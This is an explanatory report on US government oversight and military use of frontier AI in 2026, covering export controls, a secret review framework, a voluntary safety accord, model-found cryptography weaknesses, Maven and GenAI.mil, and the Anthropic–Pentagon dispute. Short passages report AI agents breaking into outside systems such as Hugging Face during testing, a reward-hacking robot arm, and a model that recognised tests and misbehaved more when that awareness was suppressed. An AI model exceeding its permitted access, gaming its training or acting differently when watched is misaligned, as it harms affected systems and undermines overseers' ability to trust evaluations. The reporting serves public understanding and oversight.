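The Trump administration lifted export restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 about three weeks after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is the export-control term for goods reaching people the rules are meant to exclude. His statement doesn't show what had changed since June 12.

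GPT-5.6 spent about a month with the government and 12 days with selected partners before it was cleared, close to the sequence in the order. But the agencies had not finished the official process, so White House staff were improvising. The public record includes the dates and the number of partners, but not which tests the government ran on GPT-5.6, what it found, or who made the final decision. OpenAI judged that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and that it fell short of the company's "critical" danger level.

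Astra did reach that level, and OpenAI said it would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The NSA's threshold is secret, but it very likely covers such a model.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time and would not publish it. The order classified the benchmarks but not the framework. In Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". At an early-August meeting, officials showed the document to selected companies but didn't let them scan or photograph it. Public knowledge of its contents therefore comes from people describing a document they no longer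 have.

*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who say the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. Nobody has clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with restricted employee access and detailed logs of who used it. These precautions are sensible because every extra copy of a model's weights gives spies another place to steal them from. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

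The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd from a safety point of view, because a check before release does the most good for open models. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-5.6 if a serious danger emerged, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. One reply is that a voluntary American process would never have reached Chinese developers such as DeepSeek anyway. According to Fortune (2026), smaller American labs and open-source developers fear that the framework will entrench closed models whose developers can present them as "government-approved".

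Officials also asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. That makes the test results more relevant to the public, but it misses anything that goes wrong earlier. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during OpenAI's own testing. Axios found in *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) that the framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

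### Is this licensing under another name?

The Trump administration's approach has critics on both the left and the right. The liberal Center for American Progress argues, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the framework is voluntary "in name only" because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that Trump's approach looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's.

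The export controls of June 12 are the best evidence for this view, since they show that the government can take a model off the market within hours. It is reasonable to infer, though not certain, that OpenAI cooperated because it feared the same treatment. Stronger claims have less support. The Center for American Progress says the administration now individually approves the release of the latest models, but its main example is GPT-5.6. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, went further in December, reporting that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", but didn't name the models or his sources. If he is right, the clause against licensing has had little practical effect.

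The current arrangement is worse for companies than licensing in one respect, because a company informally asked to delay has neither the published criteria nor the way to appeal that a licensing law would normally provide. The secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress offers the hypothetical example of a president who gives one party's national committee the newest model before an election but withholds it from the other party's.

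The think tank wants Congress to give the government temporary power to block a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An order he signed the same day made "super intelligence" the administration's official term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not sign the accord.

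*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

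Large public companies handle their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. But American law requires those companies to have their accounts audited, and executives who falsify them can go to prison. The accord creates no legal duties and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The AI companies also settle the standards among themselves, at regular meetings.

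The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Outside auditors could still make a real difference if they are free to report bad news. The board committees might too, since directors who have been warned in writing find it harder to claim later that they didn't know.

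On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (Associated Press, 2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and must deliver a report around February 1, 2027.

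Trump gave it a broad charter to keep the United States ahead in AI, protect Americans' interests and consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organizations. He did not announce any power to test or stop a model. The choice of Clayton is more informative than the charter. He oversees the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the agency's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced his selection. Nobody on the Associated Press list comes from CAISI or the Commerce Department.

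### The request to pause cryptography research

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems that no existing computer can solve in a useful amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics, which organizations are slowly adopting.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

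Later findings were more serious. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused.

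The public learned of this through conflicting government statements. On December 2, three federal bodies including the NSA said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, but that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). The mixed messages unsettled markets. By December 5, officials and companies were coordinating their statements to calm the public, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

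In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They also said they would not publish their methods.

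They defended the research and did not announce a pause, saying that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act" and that American labs are not the only ones doing research. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports of a request and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

Voluntary cooperation worked well in some ways in this episode. Companies told the government about dangerous discoveries without any legal duty to, and the discoveries stayed secret for months. Officials were able to warn organizations to change their encryption before anyone was known to have exploited the flaws. Both companies moved up their own switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. But the companies have not named the affected algorithms, so other organizations, such as a bank with hundreds of systems to upgrade,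 can't tell which systems to upgrade first.

Reporting the flaws was also much easier than pausing research would be, since Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the same encryption as everyone else. A company that pauses loses ground to any rival that quietly continues, and it can't verify that its rivals have stopped too. The government can't easily check either. The June order gives it access to a model only if the developer agrees, and only in the run-up to a release, while these discoveries came from models that the companies had not released.

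## How far have armed forces and intelligence agencies adopted AI?

The US government both tests AI and buys a lot of it. American forces now use AI software in every major military command, and more than half of Pentagon staff have tried a chatbot at work. But officials have published very little about how often these systems are wrong, and the most ambitious plans, for autonomous weapons and a new command to run them, remain mostly unimplemented.

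Officials tend to describe plans, purchases and working systems in the same confident tone, so it helps to sort their claims into four grades:

- Announced: an official has ordered or promised it.
- Funded: a legislature has provided the money, or a buyer has signed a contract. A budget request doesn't count.
- Fielded: ordinary units or offices use it in their work.
- Shown to work: outsiders can examine evidence that it does its job well enough, including how often it fails.

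Secrecy makes the last grade hard to reach. A lower grade means only that public evidence is missing, and the system may still have passed classified tests.

### The "AI-first" strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His strategy memo, issued by the Department of War (2026), set up seven "pace-setting projects":

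- Swarm Forge pairs elite military units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI.
- Agent Network develops AI agents to help plan campaigns and manage battles, up to and including strikes.
- Ender's Foundry builds AI simulations of combat.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant concerns deterrence. Hegseth described it only as a move from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results".
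- GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial AI models.
- Enterprise Agents develops agents for office work.

Each project has a single leader, reports monthly to two senior officials and had to give a first demonstration with real users within six months, by July 9. GenAI.mil is clearly in use, though the Pentagon launched it a month before the strategy. The department doesn't appear to have published results from the other six demonstrations. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026), published in June, describes the sort of product that Agent Network is meant to produce and notes continuing concerns about how to govern such agents.

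Hegseth also ordered the department to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. His list of "blockers" includes limits on data sharing, security approvals, hiring rules, and testing and certification. He told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't behave quite as intended. That attitude is reasonable for an office chatbot, whose user can catch a bad answer before it matters, but much harder to defend for software that helps choose targets.

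The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office was supposed to drive the military's adoption of AI. In the fall it became the Super Intelligence Office, in line with the administration's new term for AI. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts urged the renamed office to share as much with the public as its predecessor had.

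### Maven

The Maven Smart System is the American military's flagship AI software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The fullest public explanation is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which describes a process like this:

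1. The software combines data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and other sources on one map. The American command for the Middle East was feeding it 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and human analysts check the labels.
3. A user picks a target, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
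4. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

Most of the gain comes from cutting out clerical work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff used to move information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said analysts once spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it.

Large language models came later and let users ask questions in plain English, search documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was providing these functions in spring 2026 because it was the first frontier model on classified networks.

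Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior official, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, which fits the growth from May to January almost exactly but may be slightly too high for January to September. Every combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, was using Maven by March (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Marine Corps began a wider license on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

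Maven's cost is harder to determine. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract by $795 million, to more than $1 billion. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under the contract, and actual spending may be lower. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, with its own place in the long-term budget, by the end of September. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, but did not publish the amount for each.

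There is decent evidence that Maven makes targeting faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people and is widely considered the most efficient in American history. Exercises are easier than war because the staff aren't under fire or receiving false signals from an enemy, but the difference in staff is roughly a hundredfold, so the gain could be much smaller in war and still be large.

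Strike counts from the 2026 war with Iran are weaker evidence of AI's military value than they appear. CSIS says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and called it "magic on the battlefield". These counts depend on how many aircraft and missiles were available as well as on software, and they don't measure how many targets analysts had identified correctly.

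### Chatbots for three million staff

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, mainly for office work. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it at the end of August 2026, in versions that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, described. Officials have given several user numbers, which don't agree:

| When reported | Number | What the official said it counts |
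|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 80,000 | AI users in December 2025 |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" |
| After the first six months | Over 1.6 million | People who have ever used GenAI.mil |
| September 23, 2026 | 1.7 million | People who have ever used GenAI.mil |
| September 23, 2026 | About 500,000 | People who use it nearly every day |
| September 24, 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in a single week |

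DefenseScoop (2026) reported the first two figures, which came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Mazol gave the two figures that Harper (2026) reported on September 23 in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. The last figure is from Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. A platform can't have had more users in one week than it has ever had, so someone was probably counting visits or accounts instead of people. Michael seems to have made a similar mistake in June, when he described nearly everyone who had tried the platform as a daily user. Mazol's figures are the most believable because he separated routine users from people who had only tried it. If they are right, about one in six of the department's three million people use the platform routinely, which is still very fast growth from 80,000.

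The Department of War also says staff deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents in the first six months and cut many tasks "from months to days". That total includes agents built once and never opened again on the same basis as agents that a whole office relies on. The department hasn't said which tasks sped up or how it measured the time saved.

GenAI.mil is deployed for unclassified work, but outsiders cannot tell how well it performs. In September, Mazol still described deployment on the secret and top-secret networks as something to come, although Hegseth's January plan had called for models "at all classification levels".

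### Money for autonomous weapons

Congress has provided far less for autonomous weapons than the Pentagon wants. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which absorbed a Biden-era effort to buy thousands of cheap drones, received $225.9 million for the 2026 budget year. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Pentagon's acting comptroller called the wider drone budget "the largest investment in drone warfare and counter-drone technology in U.S. history" (DefenseScoop, 2026). That budget was only a request, so it counts as "announced" on the four-grade scale.

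The ordinary budget included only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion. The administration put the rest in a separate $350 billion request that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget bills by simple majority. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $102.5 billion of that request to "next generation technology and autonomy".

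*How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) found that none of the defense bills congressional committees had released by August contained any of the $350 billion. Several Republican lawmakers doubted that a reconciliation bill of that size could pass. A smaller bill under discussion included $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions used against Iran. The House Appropriations Committee would give the autonomous warfare group $1 billion, more than four times its 2026 budget but less than 2% of the request.

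The headline figure was also a little misleading from the start. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*, a budget analyst said the group's reconciliation money would cover five years. Spread evenly, that would be about $11 billion a year.

Totals for "AI" are even less reliable. 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* puts Pentagon spending on AI in 2026 at $13.4 billion, and its headline describes Maven as a $13 billion investment. But $13.4 billion was the Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomous systems of all kinds, mostly uncrewed aircraft, and Maven accounts for only a small part of military AI spending. Drone purchases cause similar confusion. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to buy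 about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a recent competition, but a small drone may have no AI if a pilot steers it by radio.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, Hegseth proposed putting the military's scattered drone programs under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer. It would have some of the powers of a separate service, like the Army or Navy. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up. The team's leaders set these deadlines in a memo of November 30, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

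- December 4, 2026: send instructions to the armed forces, including directions on careers in robotics.
- December 31, 2026: confer with Congress about the command's legal powers.
- January 7, 2027: send Trump a nominee for commander.
- October 1, 2027: reach initial operational capability, meaning that the command can start doing part of its job.

The first three are administrative steps that the Pentagon can probably manage on time. The last depends partly on Congress, because the new combatant command, which has so far only been announced, needs authorization in law. The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a bill that would permit a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command", but Congress had not passed the annual defense policy act when the Congressional Research Service (2026) reviewed it in early September. If Congress does not authorize the command, Hegseth can delegate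 powers he already has, according to the memo. He could probably create a working headquarters that way, though not one with the full powers he described.

### NSPM-11 and the intelligence agencies

Much less is public about the intelligence agencies, which publish nothing comparable to the Pentagon's user counts. Some of them use Maven, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, has produced many of Maven's image-recognition models.

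Trump's memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11, covers both the agencies and the armed forces. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) linked it to a growing view in the White House that they were adopting frontier AI too slowly. In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the policy has four pillars:

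- Adoption: agencies should find uses for AI, remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation: they should adapt commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers, and build their own when commercial products won't do.
- Assurance: they should test systems for reliability and security, and make sure that no company or enemy can switch off or secretly alter one that troops depend on.
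- Accountability: they must not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders remain responsible for what happens.

Trump gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive on autonomous weapons, write rules for AI in national security systems, issue a classified annex, and plan for more computing power, including an AI test range. They had 120 days, until October 3, for a longer list that included faster procurement, shared data and models, a training curriculum, a reserve of outside experts, help for companies in protecting their models, a common strategy for managing AI risks, and standard testing methods.

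Trump mentioned publication only for the risk strategy and the testing methods, so outsiders may never learn which of the other deadlines the agencies met. It is also a bit worrying that Maven had already helped to strike thousands of targets by the time Trump asked for standard testing methods. The armed forces had tested software before then, but they evidently lacked an agreed way to test AI.

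### Ukraine, China and NATO

The war in Ukraine has produced the best public evidence on AI in weapons, because radio jamming gives both sides a reason to use it. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by video link, and jamming often breaks the link in the last few hundred meters. With AI guidance, the pilot still chooses the target by marking it on the screen, and an onboard computer keeps the drone on course after the signal drops.

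The researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated in March 2025 that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Her estimate comes from field use, not a controlled trial, and crews may save better drones for easier targets, but the effect is so large that some of it is probably real. Only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI guidance. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 more guidance kits.

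Russia has also used AI guidance in drones. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U, which uses an American Nvidia chip, could search for and choose targets by itself. That would go further than guidance in the last few hundred meters, but this is Ukraine's description of an enemy weapon. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a thin fiber-optic cable, which can't be jammed and needs no AI. All these figures are old for a war in which drone designs change every few months. They support grading AI guidance as "fielded" on both sides, with partial evidence that it works.

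The public evidence on China's military AI mostly shows funding rather than use. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, reports that China's armed forces have been looking to build large language models into their command and intelligence systems. Procurement records support this in general terms. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET collected more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military had published in 2023 and 2024. Private companies and civilian universities won many of them, alongside state-owned arms makers.

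An award notice shows only that an office agreed to pay for something, not that the supplier delivered it, that any unit uses it or that it works. The most sensitive contracts are presumably secret. Americans who cite Chinese notices as proof of a Chinese lead are comparing China's orders with America's working systems. A Chinese analyst who read only Hegseth's strategy would make the same mistake in reverse, thinking that the Pentagon had far more AI in service than it does.

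NATO also signed a contract with Palantir in March 2025 for a version of Maven to serve its operational headquarters, about six months after setting out its requirements. CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's current users, so the alliance's version counts as fielded. Neither NATO nor Palantir disclosed the price, and there is no public test of the system's performance.

### How reliable are these systems?

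The most useful public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps' human analysts could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. Image recognition has surely improved since then, but the figures still matter because they come from the same unit as the impressive exercise results. Maven made the corps' targeting much faster but was worse than a person at recognizing tanks, which is fine if analysts check every label. The most important thing to know about the system is how carefully they check at 340 targets a day, and the Pentagon has released no data on that.

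CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no measurement of either. The evidence for larger speed claims is weaker. An anonymous official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together, these would be a fiftyfold gain, but nobody has published a test of it.

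Official audits have looked at management more than accuracy. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's plan to link all its sensors and weapons. Maven is now a central part of that plan. According to CSIS's summary of the report, the auditors found no framework to guide the plan and no way to track progress toward concrete goals. They also found duplicate work between the services, restrictive data rules and little awareness of lessons from earlier experiments.

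In *Off Target*, CNAS raises a different worry, that an AI system may learn the wrong objective and get better at pursuing it as it becomes more capable. Ordinary software failures can also be deadly. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two allied aircraft. But engineers can trace such errors through the code, which they can't do with a neural network because it learns its behavior from data. In one experiment that CNAS describes, a robotic arm trained on human feedback to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

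CNAS gives two reasons why the problem could be worse in war. First, enemies work hard to create situations that a model has never seen, where a hidden flaw is most likely to appear. Second, developers train commercial models to be honest and harmless, but soldiers and spies sometimes need a system to keep secrets, deceive or help to use force. Training a model to do these things only with permission is harder.

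Testing may not catch such faults. More than 80% of the time on some tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting that it was being tested, compared with less than 10% for the model before it. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, it misbehaved more often.

All of this evidence comes from experiments on commercial models, often in contrived situations, and CNAS acknowledges that models have behaved better in real use. The experiments are a good reason to test military versions separately, but they do not show that Maven or GenAI.mil has failed in these ways.

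Army Cyber Command is expanding its use of AI agents on its networks and has "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team made of agents (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). Another Army effort, Project Griffin, would let agents respond to attackers automatically. An Army official warned that vulnerable agents "roaming around" the network would give adversaries something new to attack (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*).

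### What slows adoption

Pentagon leaders complain most about computing power. Mazol said the department can't use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data, so it needs its own secure facilities, which are expensive. In September the department was asking Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program to provide them. Running the models is also expensive. Stanley said the rush to put AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", and wants staff to use smaller models where those are good enough.

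An older problem is that military offices hold data in incompatible formats and are often reluctant to share it. Hegseth tried to fix this by giving the AI office authority to release any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses the office's requests must justify the refusal within seven days. Stanley admits that the department, though good at using data for individual battles, is bad at connecting it to supplies and purchasing, which would matter more in a war that lasted months.

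Switching AI suppliers takes time. Relying on one supplier had been the quickest way for the Pentagon to start, but it left the Pentagon with no other language model ready for Maven when it fell out with Anthropic over contract terms in early 2026. Michael said that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on" and that he couldn't simply turn on a different model.

Staffing is harder to judge. Both Hegseth and Trump ordered agencies to use special pay and hiring powers for technical experts, which suggests a shortage, but neither gave a figure for its size.

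Testing takes time, and Hegseth counted it among the blockers to adoption. CNAS expects the main constraint on adoption to shift from what models can do to whether commanders trust them. If that is right, cutting tests would speed up adoption at first but slow it later, because officers who have seen a system fail would stop using it or insist on checking everything by hand.

### Announced and actual pace

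| Program | Grade in early December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Maven | Fielded; shown to work for speed | Current public data on accuracy |
| GenAI.mil | Fielded on unclassified networks | Secret and top-secret versions; evidence of time saved |
| The other six pace-setting projects | Announced | Published demonstrations |
| Army cyber agents | Fielded in part | The full team of agents |
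| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Funded at 2026 levels | Nearly all of the $54.6 billion |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Announced | A law, a commander and a budget |
| NSPM-11's tasks | Announced | Public proof of completion |
| AI-guided drones in Ukraine | Fielded by both sides | Controlled tests |
| Chinese military AI contracts | Funded | Evidence of delivery and use |
| NATO's version of Maven | Fielded | Public tests |

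Software has spread very quickly once it was ready. Maven's users increased at least fivefold in the 16 months to September 2026, and GenAI.mil went from zero to 1.7 million users in nine months. These rates are close to what officials promised, but both programs built on earlier work. Maven was nine years old when its use doubled during the Iran war, and GenAI.mil offers products that Google, OpenAI and xAI had already built for civilians.

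Elsewhere, the gap between what the Pentagon wants and what it gets is large. Hegseth wanted new models in service within 30 days of release, but ChatGPT and Grok reached an unclassified network almost eight months after his order. This is the best public test of his rule so far, though not a strict one, because adding a supplier takes more work than updating a model. The House committee's bill would provide about $1 for every $55 the Pentagon requested for autonomous weapons.

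Commercial software will therefore probably reach most American military offices within a year or so of a decision to buy it, though classified versions will probably take longer. Announced dates for new weapons and commands are much less reliable, because these depend on Congress and on factories.

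## Who decides how the military may use a company's AI model?

In practice, the Pentagon decides within the limits of the law, and most of its AI suppliers have agreed to that. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes, and in early 2026 the Pentagon responded by labeling the company a danger to national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon could legally do so, and the case is still open.

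### What Anthropic would not allow

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute and relies mostly on uncontested facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser terms than the commercial one. By January 2026 those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means letting a machine decide to kill.

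Both limits were only contract terms. Once Anthropic had handed over a model, the company couldn't see what the military asked the model or block a forbidden use. The Pentagon did not at first treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo then required similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

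Anthropic had a different reason for keeping each restriction. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for use in weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. His main argument on surveillance was that existing law was out of date. An agency may lawfully hold scattered information about millions of people, more than any team of analysts could read, but a model could assemble it into a profile of each person.

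A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department did not want either use, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, the dispute was over who had the right to rule these uses out, and no planned operation depended on the outcome.

### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act, the law on supplying the national defense, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats seem hard to justify together, since the first treats Claude as too dangerous for the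 government to use and the second implies that the government needs it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

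The formal letter, which Anthropic received on March 4, was much narrower and covered only the Pentagon's national security systems. That morning, the Pentagon's Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had signed the four-page memo justifying the designation, which called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat".

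### What a supply-chain-risk designation does

A military computer system may contain parts from many companies, and a hostile supplier could hide a flaw in its part. Congress responded with a law now known as section 3252, which lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier over the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert such a system. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the "supply-chain risk" label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

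A designated company can't supply technology, directly or through another contractor, for the Pentagon's national security systems, which are used for things like intelligence, military command and weapons. Section 3252 doesn't bind other agencies or let the secretary forbid contractors to deal with the company in unrelated work. Hegseth therefore claimed a power in his public announcement that the law doesn't give him.

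The secretary must first consult procurement officials, state in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. The supplier doesn't get the usual chance to defend itself beforehand, presumably because Congress had foreign enemies in mind.

Hegseth also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which allows immediate action in urgent cases. That law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. Companies must challenge such orders in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

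### Two courts disagree

Lin, the judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures before her in late March and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused section 3252. Michael's memo was important evidence because it said that Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had increased the risk.

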